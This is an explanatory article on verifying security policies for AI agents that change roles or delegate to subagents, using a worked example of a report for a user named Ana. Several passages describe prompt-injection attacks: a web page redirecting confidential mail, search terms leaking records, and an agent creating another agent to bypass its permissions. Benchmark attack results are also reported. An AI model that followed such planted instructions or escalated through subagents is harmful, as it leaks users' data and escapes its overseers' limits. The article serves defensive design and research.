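# Verifying security policies for AI systems that switch roles or delegate to subagents

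## Subjects, roles and subagents: what has to be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can read files, search the web, run code or send mail, and it selects each step as it works. Many agents split their work between roles or subagents. The same model may plan a task, then read confidential documents, then write to a customer, or it may give parts of the task to other agents, called subagents. The organisation running such a system usually wants different limits for different parts, and a security policy states those limits. Verifying the policy means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that the system stays within them whatever text it reads and whichever component is acting.

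That last condition causes much of the trouble. A rule that lets the mail sender send mail but forbids the record reader from sending it is clear only if someone can tell which of the two is acting. In an agent, both may be the same model, running in the same process a few seconds apart.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when the task was to keep the users of one shared computer out of each other's files. The *Glossary* of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" (1985), its criteria for judging secure computers, defines a *subject* as an active entity, generally a person, process or device, that causes information to flow among objects or changes the state of the system. An *object* is a passive entity that contains or receives information, such as a file, record or printer. The entry for *subject* also gives a stricter definition, which suits agents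 well: a subject is a process paired with a domain, the set of objects it can access. Under this definition, a running model whose permissions change from reading records to sending mail counts as two subjects, even though the process never stopped. The *acting subject* is the subject performing the current action, and a *role switch* is a change of acting subject inside one running system.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a user, a company, or a mail service with its own credentials. The same program can act for one employee and, five minutes later, for her colleague, and its permissions should change when it switches.

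A *reference monitor* stands between subjects and objects and checks every access request. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a security control from the US standards institute NIST, lists the three classic requirements: the monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. A language model meets none of them, so an agent's monitor has to be outside the model. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for limiting the authority that agents pass on, accordingly separates the actions the model proposes from those the monitor allows.

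Policies come in two kinds. An *access policy* specifies which subject may perform which operation on which object. An *information-flow policy* specifies where data, and anything derived from it, may go afterwards, or what it may influence. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a taxpayer who shows his income figures to a tax adviser. The adviser may read them but should not be able to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They called this "putting strings on information" and found few computer systems that attempted it. One that did, ADEPT, tracked the classification of every input to a file and marked the output with a *label* showing the highest classification among them.

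### Ana's report

Ana works for a company and asks a planner, P, for a report on one of the company's customers. She names the address that should receive the report. P can call three other subjects: R reads the company's confidential records, W reads web pages that anyone may have written, and M sends mail. The access policy can be written as a table.

| Subject | Read records | Read web pages | Send mail | Call others |
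|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (planner) | no | no | no | R, W, M |
| R (record reader) | yes | no | no | no |
| W (web reader) | no | yes | no | no |
| M (mail sender) | no | no | yes | no |

Two information-flow rules go with it. Confidential content may go only to the address Ana named, and nothing W reads may choose the recipient.

Here is a run that respects all of this:

1. P asks W for public news about the customer, and the request contains only the trading name from Ana's message.
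2. W reads three pages and returns a digest.
3. P asks R for the customer's payment history, and R returns an extract.
4. P writes the report and gives M the text together with the address Ana typed.
5. M sends it.

The news affected only the body of the report. Suppose instead that one of the three pages contains a sentence in small print saying that all reports on this customer must go to a certain address for review. W includes the sentence in its digest. P takes it for part of the task and gives M this second address, and M sends the payment history to a stranger. This run breaks both flow rules, although the table allows every call in it: P may call W, R and M, W may read the page, R may read the records, and M may send mail.

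Letting M send only to Ana's address would stop this run, and a sensible policy would include that rule. But P can also put a line from the records into the search terms it hands to W. W then fetches a page whose web address contains those terms, and whoever runs the site can read them in the server log. No mail is sent, and the table forbids none of the calls. There is some measured evidence for this concern. *DelegateGuard* cites a benchmark, OMNI-LEAK, in which private data leaked between agents even with access control in place.

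*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) attributes failures of this sort to systems that fix an agent's permissions at the start of a session and then judge each request without regard to earlier ones. The agent can then combine permitted actions into a prohibited outcome. Permitted actions can also add up to more than a quantity limit allows. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each of them one purchase. Each purchasing agent keeps to its limit, but together they buy the user two items.

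### Three ways the acting subject changes

The example doesn't specify how P passes work to R, W and M. Current products do this in at least three ways, which differ in what remains from the previous subject.

**One model changes role.** *Orchestration and handoffs*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation. For example, a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent, which is then responsible for the next reply. The instructions and tools change, but the context mostly stays the same, since the receiving agent gets the earlier conversation unless the developer filters it. If P became M by a handoff, the sentence from the web page would still be in the context when M filled in the address line. The credentials may also stay the same. If all the roles run under one service account, a mail server receives the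 same login from the planner as from the sender. The agent normally still serves the same person.

**A parent calls an existing subagent.** OpenAI contrasts the handoff with using agents as tools, where a manager calls a specialist for a bounded job and keeps control of the answer. Most delegation in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tool access and permissions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that a subagent starts without the conversation history and returns only its result. The context therefore changes almost completely, which is a gain because R never sees what W read. The tools change only if somebody has restricted them. Anthropic notes that a subagent whose definition omits the list of tools inherits every tool available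 to subagents.

Results and tasks still cross the boundary. R's extract brings confidential text into P's context, and W's digest brings in untrusted text. P also sends each subagent its task in P's own words. The subagent is still serving Ana, but it receives its orders from P and cannot reliably tell which of them came from her. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so a subagent tends to treat whatever arrives from upstream as authorized.

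**A parent creates a new subagent.** A Claude Code subagent is defined in a text file, which Claude can write when a user asks for one. The software detects the new definition within a few seconds, and the next delegation can use it. This new subject has its own instructions, tools and permission mode, as well as connections to further tool servers if the file defines them. Whoever wrote the policy has never seen it. Anthropic documents some restrictions, including an allowlist of the subagent types a main agent may start and a maximum nesting depth. A fork, which continues from a copy of the current conversation, inherits exactly its parent's tools.

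An agent that can create other agents can also get around the table. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and so configures and launches another agent to take it. In Ana's case, P may not read records, so it would define a second record reader and also give it a mail tool. The same work lists "orphaned instances", subagents that keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor. It is hard to say whom these subagents serve.

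*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a chain of delegation between agents that ideally starts with permission granted by a human. Practice seems to fall short of this. Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, says in a Help Net Security interview (*Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*) that one agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and may create another agent to do part of the job. If the log then shows only that a service account read sensitive data, nobody can tell who authorised the access or why. Scott works for a vendor, so his forecast should be treated with caution, but his point about the log does not depend on it.

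### The confused deputy

What happened to P in the second run is known as the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost.

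The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and he got the compiler to write to it for him. Hardy rules out most of the possible causes. The routine that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to write to that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one a given write should use.

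Tymshare's first repair was a "switch hats" system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. This is a role switch in the sense used here, and it would have saved the billing data. It did not generalise well, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and authority over things other than files had its own mechanisms. Agents add a difficulty that Hardy had no reason to consider. A compiler selects its hat in fixed code that a reviewer can read, whereas a language model's selection depends on everything in the prompt, including W's digest.

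Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a ticket for his own output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because he had none. Ana could likewise give M a ticket that works only for her address. Tickets would not stop the search-term leak, because W holds a valid ticket to the web.

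Formal definitions of the attack differ over whose authority counts. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent whose action accesses a resource that the agent has permission to use but the authenticated user does not. Its example is an employee who asks an agent with administrative rights for everyone's salary. The definition also covers Hardy's compiler, but not Ana's case, because she is entitled to the records and the person who gains from the second run is the author of a web page, who never logged in. To cover such cases, the definition has to consider who influenced the agent's action as well as the user's identity. Rajani, Garg and Rezk went in that direction in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which relates freedom from these attacks to information-flow integrity, the requirement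 that untrusted input must not affect protected actions.

### How agents differ from ordinary distributed software

A conventional reporting service could also fetch records and news and send mail. Its programmer would write the sequence of calls once, and a reviewer could read the code and confirm that no text from the news feed ever reaches the address field. Zhou and Zhang explain that in conventional distributed systems, the code fixes which component calls which and keeps control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent instead composes the sequence of calls at run time, from natural-language text that mixes instructions with outside observations.

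Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants the main safeguards to be in the deterministic software around it. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion, that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly to Ana's task, this rule is safe but stops the report from being sent,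 because P has only the rights of an anonymous web author once it has read W's digest. The policy has to let web text affect the body of the report but not the address, which requires labels on the data.

If the main agent drops a restriction when it delegates a task, the component at the end of the chain cannot make up for the loss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. The main agent reads a message containing a hostile instruction and passes the instruction to a finance subagent, without the restriction that the task is read-only. The subagent's tool holds a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can establish who made the call, but not that a sentence in an email caused it.

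Zhou and Zhang draw three consequences for whoever has to authorise an agent. First, the plan is often incomplete when the user approves a goal, and the agent later finds its own route. Two adequate routes can need very different authority. P might analyse the records locally or send them to an outside service, which would be a disclosure that Ana never considered. Second, informing a decision is different from authorising it. If Ana had named the recipient only as "our contact at the partner firm", a trusted directory could supply the address, because that choice lies within her grant. A retrieved document that requests copying in someone else has no authority to enlarge the grant. Third, work goes on in parallel and effects come late. A subagent may continue after its parent has changed the plan, and a message may still be queued after its approval no longer holds.

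### The order of work

Such a system has to be verified in order, because each step assumes that the previous one holds. The first step is to check the policy, which must depend on both the acting subject and the person served. The second is to check what evidence may justify a role switch. Separate rules for the web reader and the mail sender give no protection if a sentence on a web page can switch the system from one role to the other.

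Once both are settled, one can try to prove that the limits hold. For access, Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could access file X. Answering this requires checking his present permissions, but also whether he can change the permissions on X, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. For information flow, the property to prove is usually noninterference, which means that changing forbidden inputs does not change what a given observer can see.

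Proofs of this kind concern a model of the system, so the enforcing software needs a check of its own. Zhou and Zhang show how it can go wrong with every component correct by its own lights. A user permits one summary to go to Alice, and the written policy records exactly that, but the credential issued from it contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential and delivers to Bob. Write Q for the approved policy, C(Q) for the credentials and rules that implement it, E(C(Q)) for all the effects those controls allow, and α for the translation of real effects into the terms of the policy. Their requirement is then

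α(E(C(Q))) ⊆ ⟦Q⟧,

where ⟦Q⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Delivery to Bob lies outside that set. A machine can check the condition if the policy and the descriptions of the tools use a sufficiently simple logic, if the translation never overlooks a resource that a call might touch, and if no effect can bypass the controls.

The last step is learned delegation, in which a trained model decides whether to hand over work, to whom, and with what context. It comes last because each earlier step relies on assumptions about who can call whom and what passes between them, and a trained model may change both.

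## Writing a policy that depends on which component is acting

Colleagues would understand "R may read customer records for the report", but a machine cannot check it because it doesn't specify which running process counts as R, whose report it is, or whether R may keep reading after Ana cancels the task. The policy writer has to define each of these using facts that the reference monitor can look up when a request arrives.

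### What the state must record

A checkable rule is a function permit(a, σ), where a is the requested action and σ is the state of the system. For agents, the state needs at least four parts, σ = (s, u, c, H): the acting subject s, the principal u it serves, the delegation chain c from u to s, and the history H of what the system has read and done. When R opens the payment history in Ana's run, s is R, u is Ana, c is Ana → P → R, and H contains the web pages and W's digest.

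An ordinary access table uses only s, but Ana's policy also needs the rest. Whether R may open a record depends on Ana's rights. The chain distinguishes an R that P started for Ana from one that another agent started on no user's behalf. History matters for the search-term leak because a request from W is harmless before P has seen the records, but the same request may disclose information from them afterwards.

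Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, argue for adding human approvals, the budget spent, the output produced and the audit evidence to the list, because security is a property of the whole execution path. An agent is capable if at least one path reaches the goal, but it is reliable only if every event on the path it took was permissible. The budget belongs in the state for the same reason, as the case of the two purchasing agents showed.

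### Four candidates for the subject

Suppose first that the subject is the model, meaning its weights. If the same weights play P, R, W and M, the access table has only one row, which permits reading records, reading the web and sending mail. No rule can then give the reader and the sender different permissions. The model is a useful subject only for rules such as "no unreviewed model may handle customer data". An ordinary run does not change the weights, so nothing R reads can reach W through them. However, because W and P share weights, a web page that misleads W may well mislead P too.

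The process, or more precisely its context window, is a better unit for tracking information, because anything in the window may affect the next output. It separates a subagent from its parent, but not P from M after a handoff within one conversation, where the information stays the same but the permissions should change. Separate windows can also share a memory. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which one agent serves several people over different messaging channels. Each person has a separate transcript, but the framework feeds a common memory into every model call, so one person's information can appear in another's conversation.

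People write policies in terms of roles such as "record reader", and a component's role stays the same after a restart or a change of model. But a rule about roles applies equally to a record reader working for Ana and one working for her colleague Ben.

Using the whole delegation chain as the subject does tell them apart. If the subject is Ana → P → R, a rule can let R read only when Ana's planner, P, has called it, and can cut off everything below P at once. This requires something outside the models to record every link, and rules that list exact chains break as soon as P inserts another subagent. The chain also doesn't record what its members have read.

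Credentials complicate all four choices. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes speaking, authorising and acting, and notes that independent credential holders need not correspond one to one with agents. In its framework, each protected action has a list of signer sets that can authorise it, such as any two of three signers. If P and M sign with the same service account, they count as one signer under such a rule.

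A workable compromise is to define the subject as one running instance of a component in a fixed role, and to record the person it serves, the delegation chain and the history separately in the state. This is close to the Orange Book's definition of a subject as a process paired with a domain.

### Roles that exist only in the prompt

A developer can create a role by writing "You are now the mail sender and have no access to records" in the prompt. But if the process still holds the credential for the records, a request to read them will succeed. The sentence describes how the model should behave but doesn't change the subject the monitor checks. A role is an enforced subject only if something outside the model treats requests differently once the role changes.

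Common tools offer little help with this. *Delegation Without Trust* compares four widely used agent frameworks and finds that three have no built-in confinement and the fourth has partial confinement. A default agent runtime failed against all four threats the paper analyzes: confused deputies, stolen or replayed tokens, privilege escalation through prompt injection, and compromised subagents.

In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) set out to measure the difference between describing a boundary and enforcing one. They call the first *prompt annotation*, such as putting delimiters around a retrieved document with a note that the text between them is only data. The second is a *projection*, which removes whatever the policy forbids. For a policy π, G_π and P_π are diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. G_π keeps the features of an observation that the caller may see, and P_π keeps the actions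 that the caller may take. If φ(y) lists the actions proposed in an output y, a violation occurs when (I − P_π)φ(y) is not zero, meaning that y proposes a forbidden action. Delimiters compute neither projection, so the model still receives the forbidden text.

The benchmark has three games, and every attack in them has a harmless twin with the same user request:

- **Instruction integrity.** The user wants a one-sentence summary of a document, and a footer in the document demands that the model output a certain marker.
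- **Retrieval confidentiality.** The user asks about one tenant of a shared system, but the context also contains another tenant's passphrase and a comment asking for it.
- **Capability integrity.** The user permits only a tool that creates tickets, and a tool's output tells the model to send an external email.

Alpay and Alpay also recorded whether each defence did what they call closing the channel, which means removing the forbidden marker or action name before the model ran. They tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on eight instances of each game. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

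| Defence | Marker output | Passphrase leaked | Forbidden action proposed | Channels closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.938 | 0.000 |
| Delimiters | 0.062 | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.000 |
| Pattern filter | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| Filter by tenant | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Tool allowlist | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Combined | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

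Across the games, 21 of 48 attacks succeeded with delimiters (0.438) and 18 of 48 with no defence (0.375), too small a difference to show that delimiters do harm. Delimiters reduced forbidden actions but increased leaks. The first game is a weak test of any defence, because the undefended models ignored the footer every time.

The enforced restrictions show a clearer pattern, in which each protected only what it covered. The tenant filter stopped every leak, but the forbidden action still succeeded in all 16 attacks. Some of this follows from the design, since the combined defence redacts strings that look like the test's own secrets. A paraphrased secret would have counted as safe. The models also only proposed actions, so the test involved no check before execution.

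The argument for enforcement rests less on these numbers than on a bound in the same work. Let q be the probability that a defence leaves the channel open, δ the highest probability that the model invents the forbidden item when the channel is closed, and r the probability that a validator misses a proposed violation. The risk of an executed violation is then at most

r(q + (1 − q)δ).

For a defence that only annotates the prompt, q is 1 and the bound reduces to r, so only the validator provides a guarantee. A larger model may well resist these attacks better, but that would be a tendency observed in testing, and the bound would stay the same.

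### Relations over users, agents and scopes

One way to write enforceable rules is to derive permissions from relationships. For example, Ana may read a document because she is a viewer of the folder that contains it. Google's Zanzibar authorisation system and OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on it, both work this way. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) extends the approach to agents without rewriting the rules an organisation already has for people.

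They add three types of object: agents, sessions and scopes. A session is a live instance of an agent, and a scope is an area of work such as a department or project. An agent may view a folder only if it belongs to two sets at once:

agents who may view F = InScope(F) ∩ Delegated(F).

InScope(F) contains the agents with an active session in the folder's scope or in a scope above it. Delegated(F) contains the agents reachable by following delegation links from a human viewer of the folder. R can therefore read Ana's customer folder only while the links Ana → P and P → R exist, R has an active session in the sales scope, the folder belongs to that scope, and Ana is a viewer of the folder. Links can also have conditions, such as an expiry time.

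Ibrahim and Li prove two results about the extended rules. First, every human keeps exactly the same permissions as before. Second, if an agent passes the check for an object, then some human has permission for that object, a valid chain of delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. The proof relies on agents being a new type, disjoint from all existing principals. An agent can therefore pass only through the added branch of the rule, which is the intersection above.

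The main example is a coding assistant. A planner working for Alice delegates document reading to one agent and repository changes to another. A design document contains a malicious instruction to push code to production. The document reader may try to follow it, but it holds no delegation for the repository, so its push fails. This result depends on details the policy's author fills in, because a delegation link in the published schema does not name a permission. A read-only delegation therefore needs a condition on the link or a narrower scope. The rules also ignore what an agent has read, so if the planner passes the instruction to the agent with repository rights, that agent's push passes the check.

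The experiments measured speed and did not include attacks. Ibrahim and Li built synthetic versions of a document store and a workplace chat system, the largest with 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relations. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds. With agents, the mean check took up to 2.2 times as long as without them, but the runs with agents also included writes, which the baseline runs did not.

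### Rules over a graph of events

Palumbo and colleagues write policies that refer to the history. They now call their tool FORGE, but an earlier version of their work was titled *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an edge from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. A model's reply depends on every message in the history it received. Extra edges may cause needless blocking, but if an edge is missing, the policy can't take part of the history into account.

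The rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements over facts, in which every query terminates. The following rule forbids an external message that untrusted text has influenced and that contains sensitive data:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

`:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Other rules pass the marks `Tainted` and `HasSecret` along the edges of the graph. The agent may still read the outside document, open the sensitive file and send mail. The rule blocks only a message whose history includes both kinds of input.

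When the agent requests an action, FORGE holds the action back and collects facts about it, the authenticated identity behind it and everything the action may depend on. A denial overrides a permission, and a configured default applies when no rule matches. The policy engine itself verifies the certificate, login token or API key, so an agent's process cannot obtain a role by claiming it.

One test used a rule that depends on both the agent and the user it serves. MALADE is a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes in the US Food and Drug Administration's label database. FORGE let a request through only if it came from the designated database agent, if that same instance had obtained a supervisor's approval, and if the user it served had the role `fda-access`. The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached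 the correct answer in every trial either way. In a smaller test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent whose only safeguard was a prompt against exfiltration sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it sent them in none of the five trials.

Enforcing a policy can improve task success. On a customer-service benchmark, average success rose with enforcement from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, apparently because agents could correct themselves after a denial. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

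The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. It doesn't cover an agent that writes directly to a network socket. FORGE also enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. If a language model translates a written policy into Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. Because the translated policy is a logic program, its author can also check it for contradictions before deployment and determine when it would block a given action.

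### Ana's policy as rules

Ana's policy fits into a few lines in this style. Here, i is one running instance of a component, u is a person and t is a task.

```
// For traces the calls back to the person who opened the task.
For(i, u, t) :- Opened(u, t, i).
For(i, u, t) :- Called(j, i), For(j, u, t).
```

// Who may do what.
Allow(a) :- By(a, i), Is(i, "P"), Call(a, c), Helper(c).
Allow(a) :- By(a, i), Is(i, "R"), ReadRecord(a, f), For(i, u, t), MayRead(u, f).
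Allow(a) :- By(a, i), Is(i, "W"), FetchPage(a).
Allow(a) :- By(a, i), Is(i, "M"), SendMail(a, to), For(i, u, t), Named(u, t, to).

// What has already happened.
Secret(e) :- RecordResult(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- FetchPage(a), Secret(a).
```

`Helper` is true of R, W and M. The policy must deny by default. Otherwise, the empty cells of the access table have no effect. `Named` must come from Ana's authenticated message, never from P's restatement of it. The monitor must supply `Is` and `Called`.

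The honest run passes. In the run with the planted address, M asks to write to someone Ana never named, and the monitor blocks the message because no `Allow` rule applies. The policy's last line blocks the search-term leak, because P's request to W depends on R's extract. That line also stops P from using the web once it has seen the records, even for a harmless query, because the graph records possible dependence and not content. P therefore has to do its web research before it sees the records.

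To prevent web text from choosing the recipient, the policy checks that the message is going to the one address Ana named. Denying every message that depends on a web page would block her report, because P had W's digest in view when it wrote the text. With only one permitted address, a web page can't change where the report goes, although it may still affect whether P sends it. If Ana had named two addresses, a page could influence which one P chose, and the message would still satisfy every rule. Preventing that would require a separate label on the address argument.

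Checking arguments separately has a measurable benefit. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection, using a GPT-4o agent whose prompt repeated the user's request. Without a monitor, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. With a policy that blocks consequential calls once untrusted text is in the context, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. With a policy that checks where each action and its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, still far fewer than without a monitor.

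### Two common errors

The first error is to judge each call alone. If the last three lines of Ana's policy are deleted, the remaining rules still look sensible, but W may now fetch a web address that contains the payment history. AgentDojo's own tool filter works roughly this way. A model reads the user's request and selects the tools the task needs, and the agent may call only those. In the same test, the filter let through 3.1% of attacks and preserved 73.4% of tasks, so judging by tool has some value. But it cannot distinguish a search for a trading name from one that also includes an overdue balance. Muruaga checks each request against earlier actions to catch such combinations, and reports that AgentDojo utility fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

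The second error is to name the agent but not the person it serves. Suppose Ben may read a customer's file and Ana may not, and both have delegated to the same long-running agent R. Ana asks R for the file. Ibrahim and Li ask why an agent may act on a resource "on behalf of user U", but their run-time query, Check(agent, can_view, resource), omits U. The check passes because Ben is a viewer and a valid chain leads from Ben to R. Their theorem holds because there is an authorised human, but Ana reads a file she may not read. To prevent this, the query must include the person served, and the permission and the chain must both start from that person. Giving every task its own agent identity has the same effect, because each chain then has only one human at its root.

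Ana's Datalog policy can still go wrong in this way, even though it mentions the person. If a single instance of R answers both Ana and Ben, the second rule derives `For` facts for both of them, and Ben's fact satisfies the rule for a read that Ana requested. So either every call must start a fresh instance, or the monitor must attach the person's identity to each request. Under MALADE's policy, which takes the first approach, each delegation to the database agent opens a new session, and approval from an earlier session does not count. This caused 40 denials in the 15 trials. After these denials, the agent asked for approval and tried again, and the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

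## Deciding what justifies a change of acting subject

Ana's Datalog policy relies on two facts that the monitor supplies: `Is`, the role of a running instance, and `Called`, the instance that started it. Before recording either, the monitor must decide whether to allow the change of subject. P may request that the monitor start R, or a process that has been planning may request to switch to the mail sender role.

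A switch is justified only if the new subject holds the authority it is about to use and the switch serves the task Ana delegated. For R, holding that authority means having a chain of grants that starts with Ana. A switch can meet the first condition and fail the second. In the run with the planted address, P was entitled to call M and M was entitled to send mail, but the call served the author of a web page rather than Ana's task. Logic and cryptography can largely establish whether a subject has authority. Checking whether a switch serves the task is much harder, and most designs instead rely on limits that someone sets in advance.

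### Says, speaks for and quoting

The best-known logic of authority dates from 1993, when its four authors were thinking about users who log in to workstations, which then make requests to servers. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) uses a small vocabulary:

- **A says s** means that principal A has made the statement s, which may be a fact or a request. Cryptographic keys count as principals, so a message signed with the key K is written K says s.
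- **A ⇒ B**, read "A speaks for B", means that whatever A says, B says too.
- **B|A**, read "B quoting A", is the principal that speaks when B reports A's words. B|A says s means that B says that A says s.
- **A controls s** means that if A says s, then s holds. The access list for a request is the list of principals who control it.

If P speaks for Ana, P can do everything Ana can. Quoting Ana proves very little, because anyone can quote anyone. Delegation lies between the two. The principal "P for Ana" is P quoting Ana, backed by proof that Ana has delegated to P. Abadi and colleagues write this delegation as "P serves Ana". A server can give P for Ana fewer rights than Ana has, for instance because the machine P runs on is untrusted. It can also give P for Ana more rights than Ana has. In one of their examples, a file server lets a trusted machine read a program that its user may only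 run, because the machine will not show the user the contents.

### Ana's record request, step by step

Let q be the request to open the customer's payment history, which the record store must grant or deny. Assume the store has everyone's public keys from an authority it trusts.

1. Ana says (P serves Ana). Her login session signs this when she submits the task.
2. The store trusts Ana to choose who serves her, so P serves Ana.
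3. P|Ana says (R serves (P for Ana)). P passes on part of the work, quoting Ana.
4. Because P serves Ana, P's quotation counts as a statement by P for Ana. So (P for Ana) says (R serves (P for Ana)).
5. The store trusts P for Ana to choose its own delegates, so R serves (P for Ana).
6. R says (P for Ana) says q. This is R's signed request.
7. From steps 5 and 6, (R for (P for Ana)) says q.
8. The access list for q contains R for (P for Ana), so the store opens the file.

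Suppose a web page causes W to request the same file. W can sign the statement "(P for Ana) says q", since quoting needs no permission. But if P never delegated anything to W, the store cannot apply step 5. It has only W|(P for Ana) says q, a quotation that matches nothing on the list.

In Ana's run, however, P called W to look for news. If P delegated to W in the same general terms as to R, the first seven steps also work for W, and the store can derive that (W for (P for Ana)) says q. The derivation then fails only at step 8, because W is not on the access list. If an administrator shortened the list to "any helper working for P for Ana", the derivation would succeed. Delegating to W in a restricted role is safer because the derivation then fails earlier.

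W can also get at the records without requesting them itself. Its digest may lead P to have R fetch another customer's file that Ana is also allowed to see. All eight steps then hold, so the store has a sound proof of authority for a request that Ana never wanted.

The logic also has limits on the authority side. It leaves out time, so an old request replayed by an attacker has the same derivation as a fresh one, and implementations have to add timestamps and expiry dates. No algorithm can decide every question in the general logic, so Abadi and colleagues give a restricted version with a practical algorithm, which compares the requester's delegation chain with each list entry, position by position. The two chains must have the same length, so a request fails if P inserts an extra subagent, unless the entry uses a notation that allows any number of intermediaries from a named group.

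### Changing roles inside one process

The logic also covers roles. "A as sender" is A quoting the role, written A|sender, and one of the assumptions is that A is at least as powerful as A in any role. Adopting a role can therefore reduce a principal's powers but never add to them. This fits an administrator who works as a normal user most of the day, but it doesn't fit a planner that becomes a mail sender, because the sender can do something the planner cannot.

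We can express Ana's case by letting the process X hold both sets of rights and act either as X as planner or as X as sender. X as planner cannot recover X's full powers on its own, so it cannot become X as sender. Whatever holds X's own credential has to make the switch. Abadi and colleagues allow a process to keep a user's original credential and use it "when instructed". That suits fixed code but not a language model that reads web pages. The software that runs the model should keep X's credential, and the model's requests should use only the credential of its current role.

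### What a token proves

In practice, the derivation travels in a token, a signed record that a program presents with its request. The most widely used family of tokens belongs to OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), specify how a program can trade one token for another when it calls the next service. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` entry naming P, which the token server can check before letting P act for her. This roughly corresponds to step 1. After two exchanges, the token that R presents could contain the following:

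```
{ "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "R",
           "act": { "sub": "P" } } }
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, R, and the inner one names the previous actor, P. A token can instead name only Ana, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The record store then cannot distinguish R from Ana. In the logic, R would speak for Ana within the token's limits.

The nested entries look like the chain R for (P for Ana), but the standard forbids the store from using earlier actors to decide access. The store may consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information. A store that follows the standard can therefore check that R is acting for Ana, but it cannot refuse R on the grounds that the wrong agent called it. The history is also only the token server's account of what happened, because P does not sign its entry.

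Broad tokens create another gap, because a program that requests several permissions for several services is requesting every combination of them. A single token with read and write permissions for the record store and the mail server would let R write records and read mail, as well as read records and write mail.

Standards for agent identity were still unsettled in mid-2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent delegated actors or say what type of entity they are. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) finds no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part. Both are individual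 Internet-Drafts, from April and June 2026, and neither is a standard. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but according to *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), it was still collecting public comments that spring.

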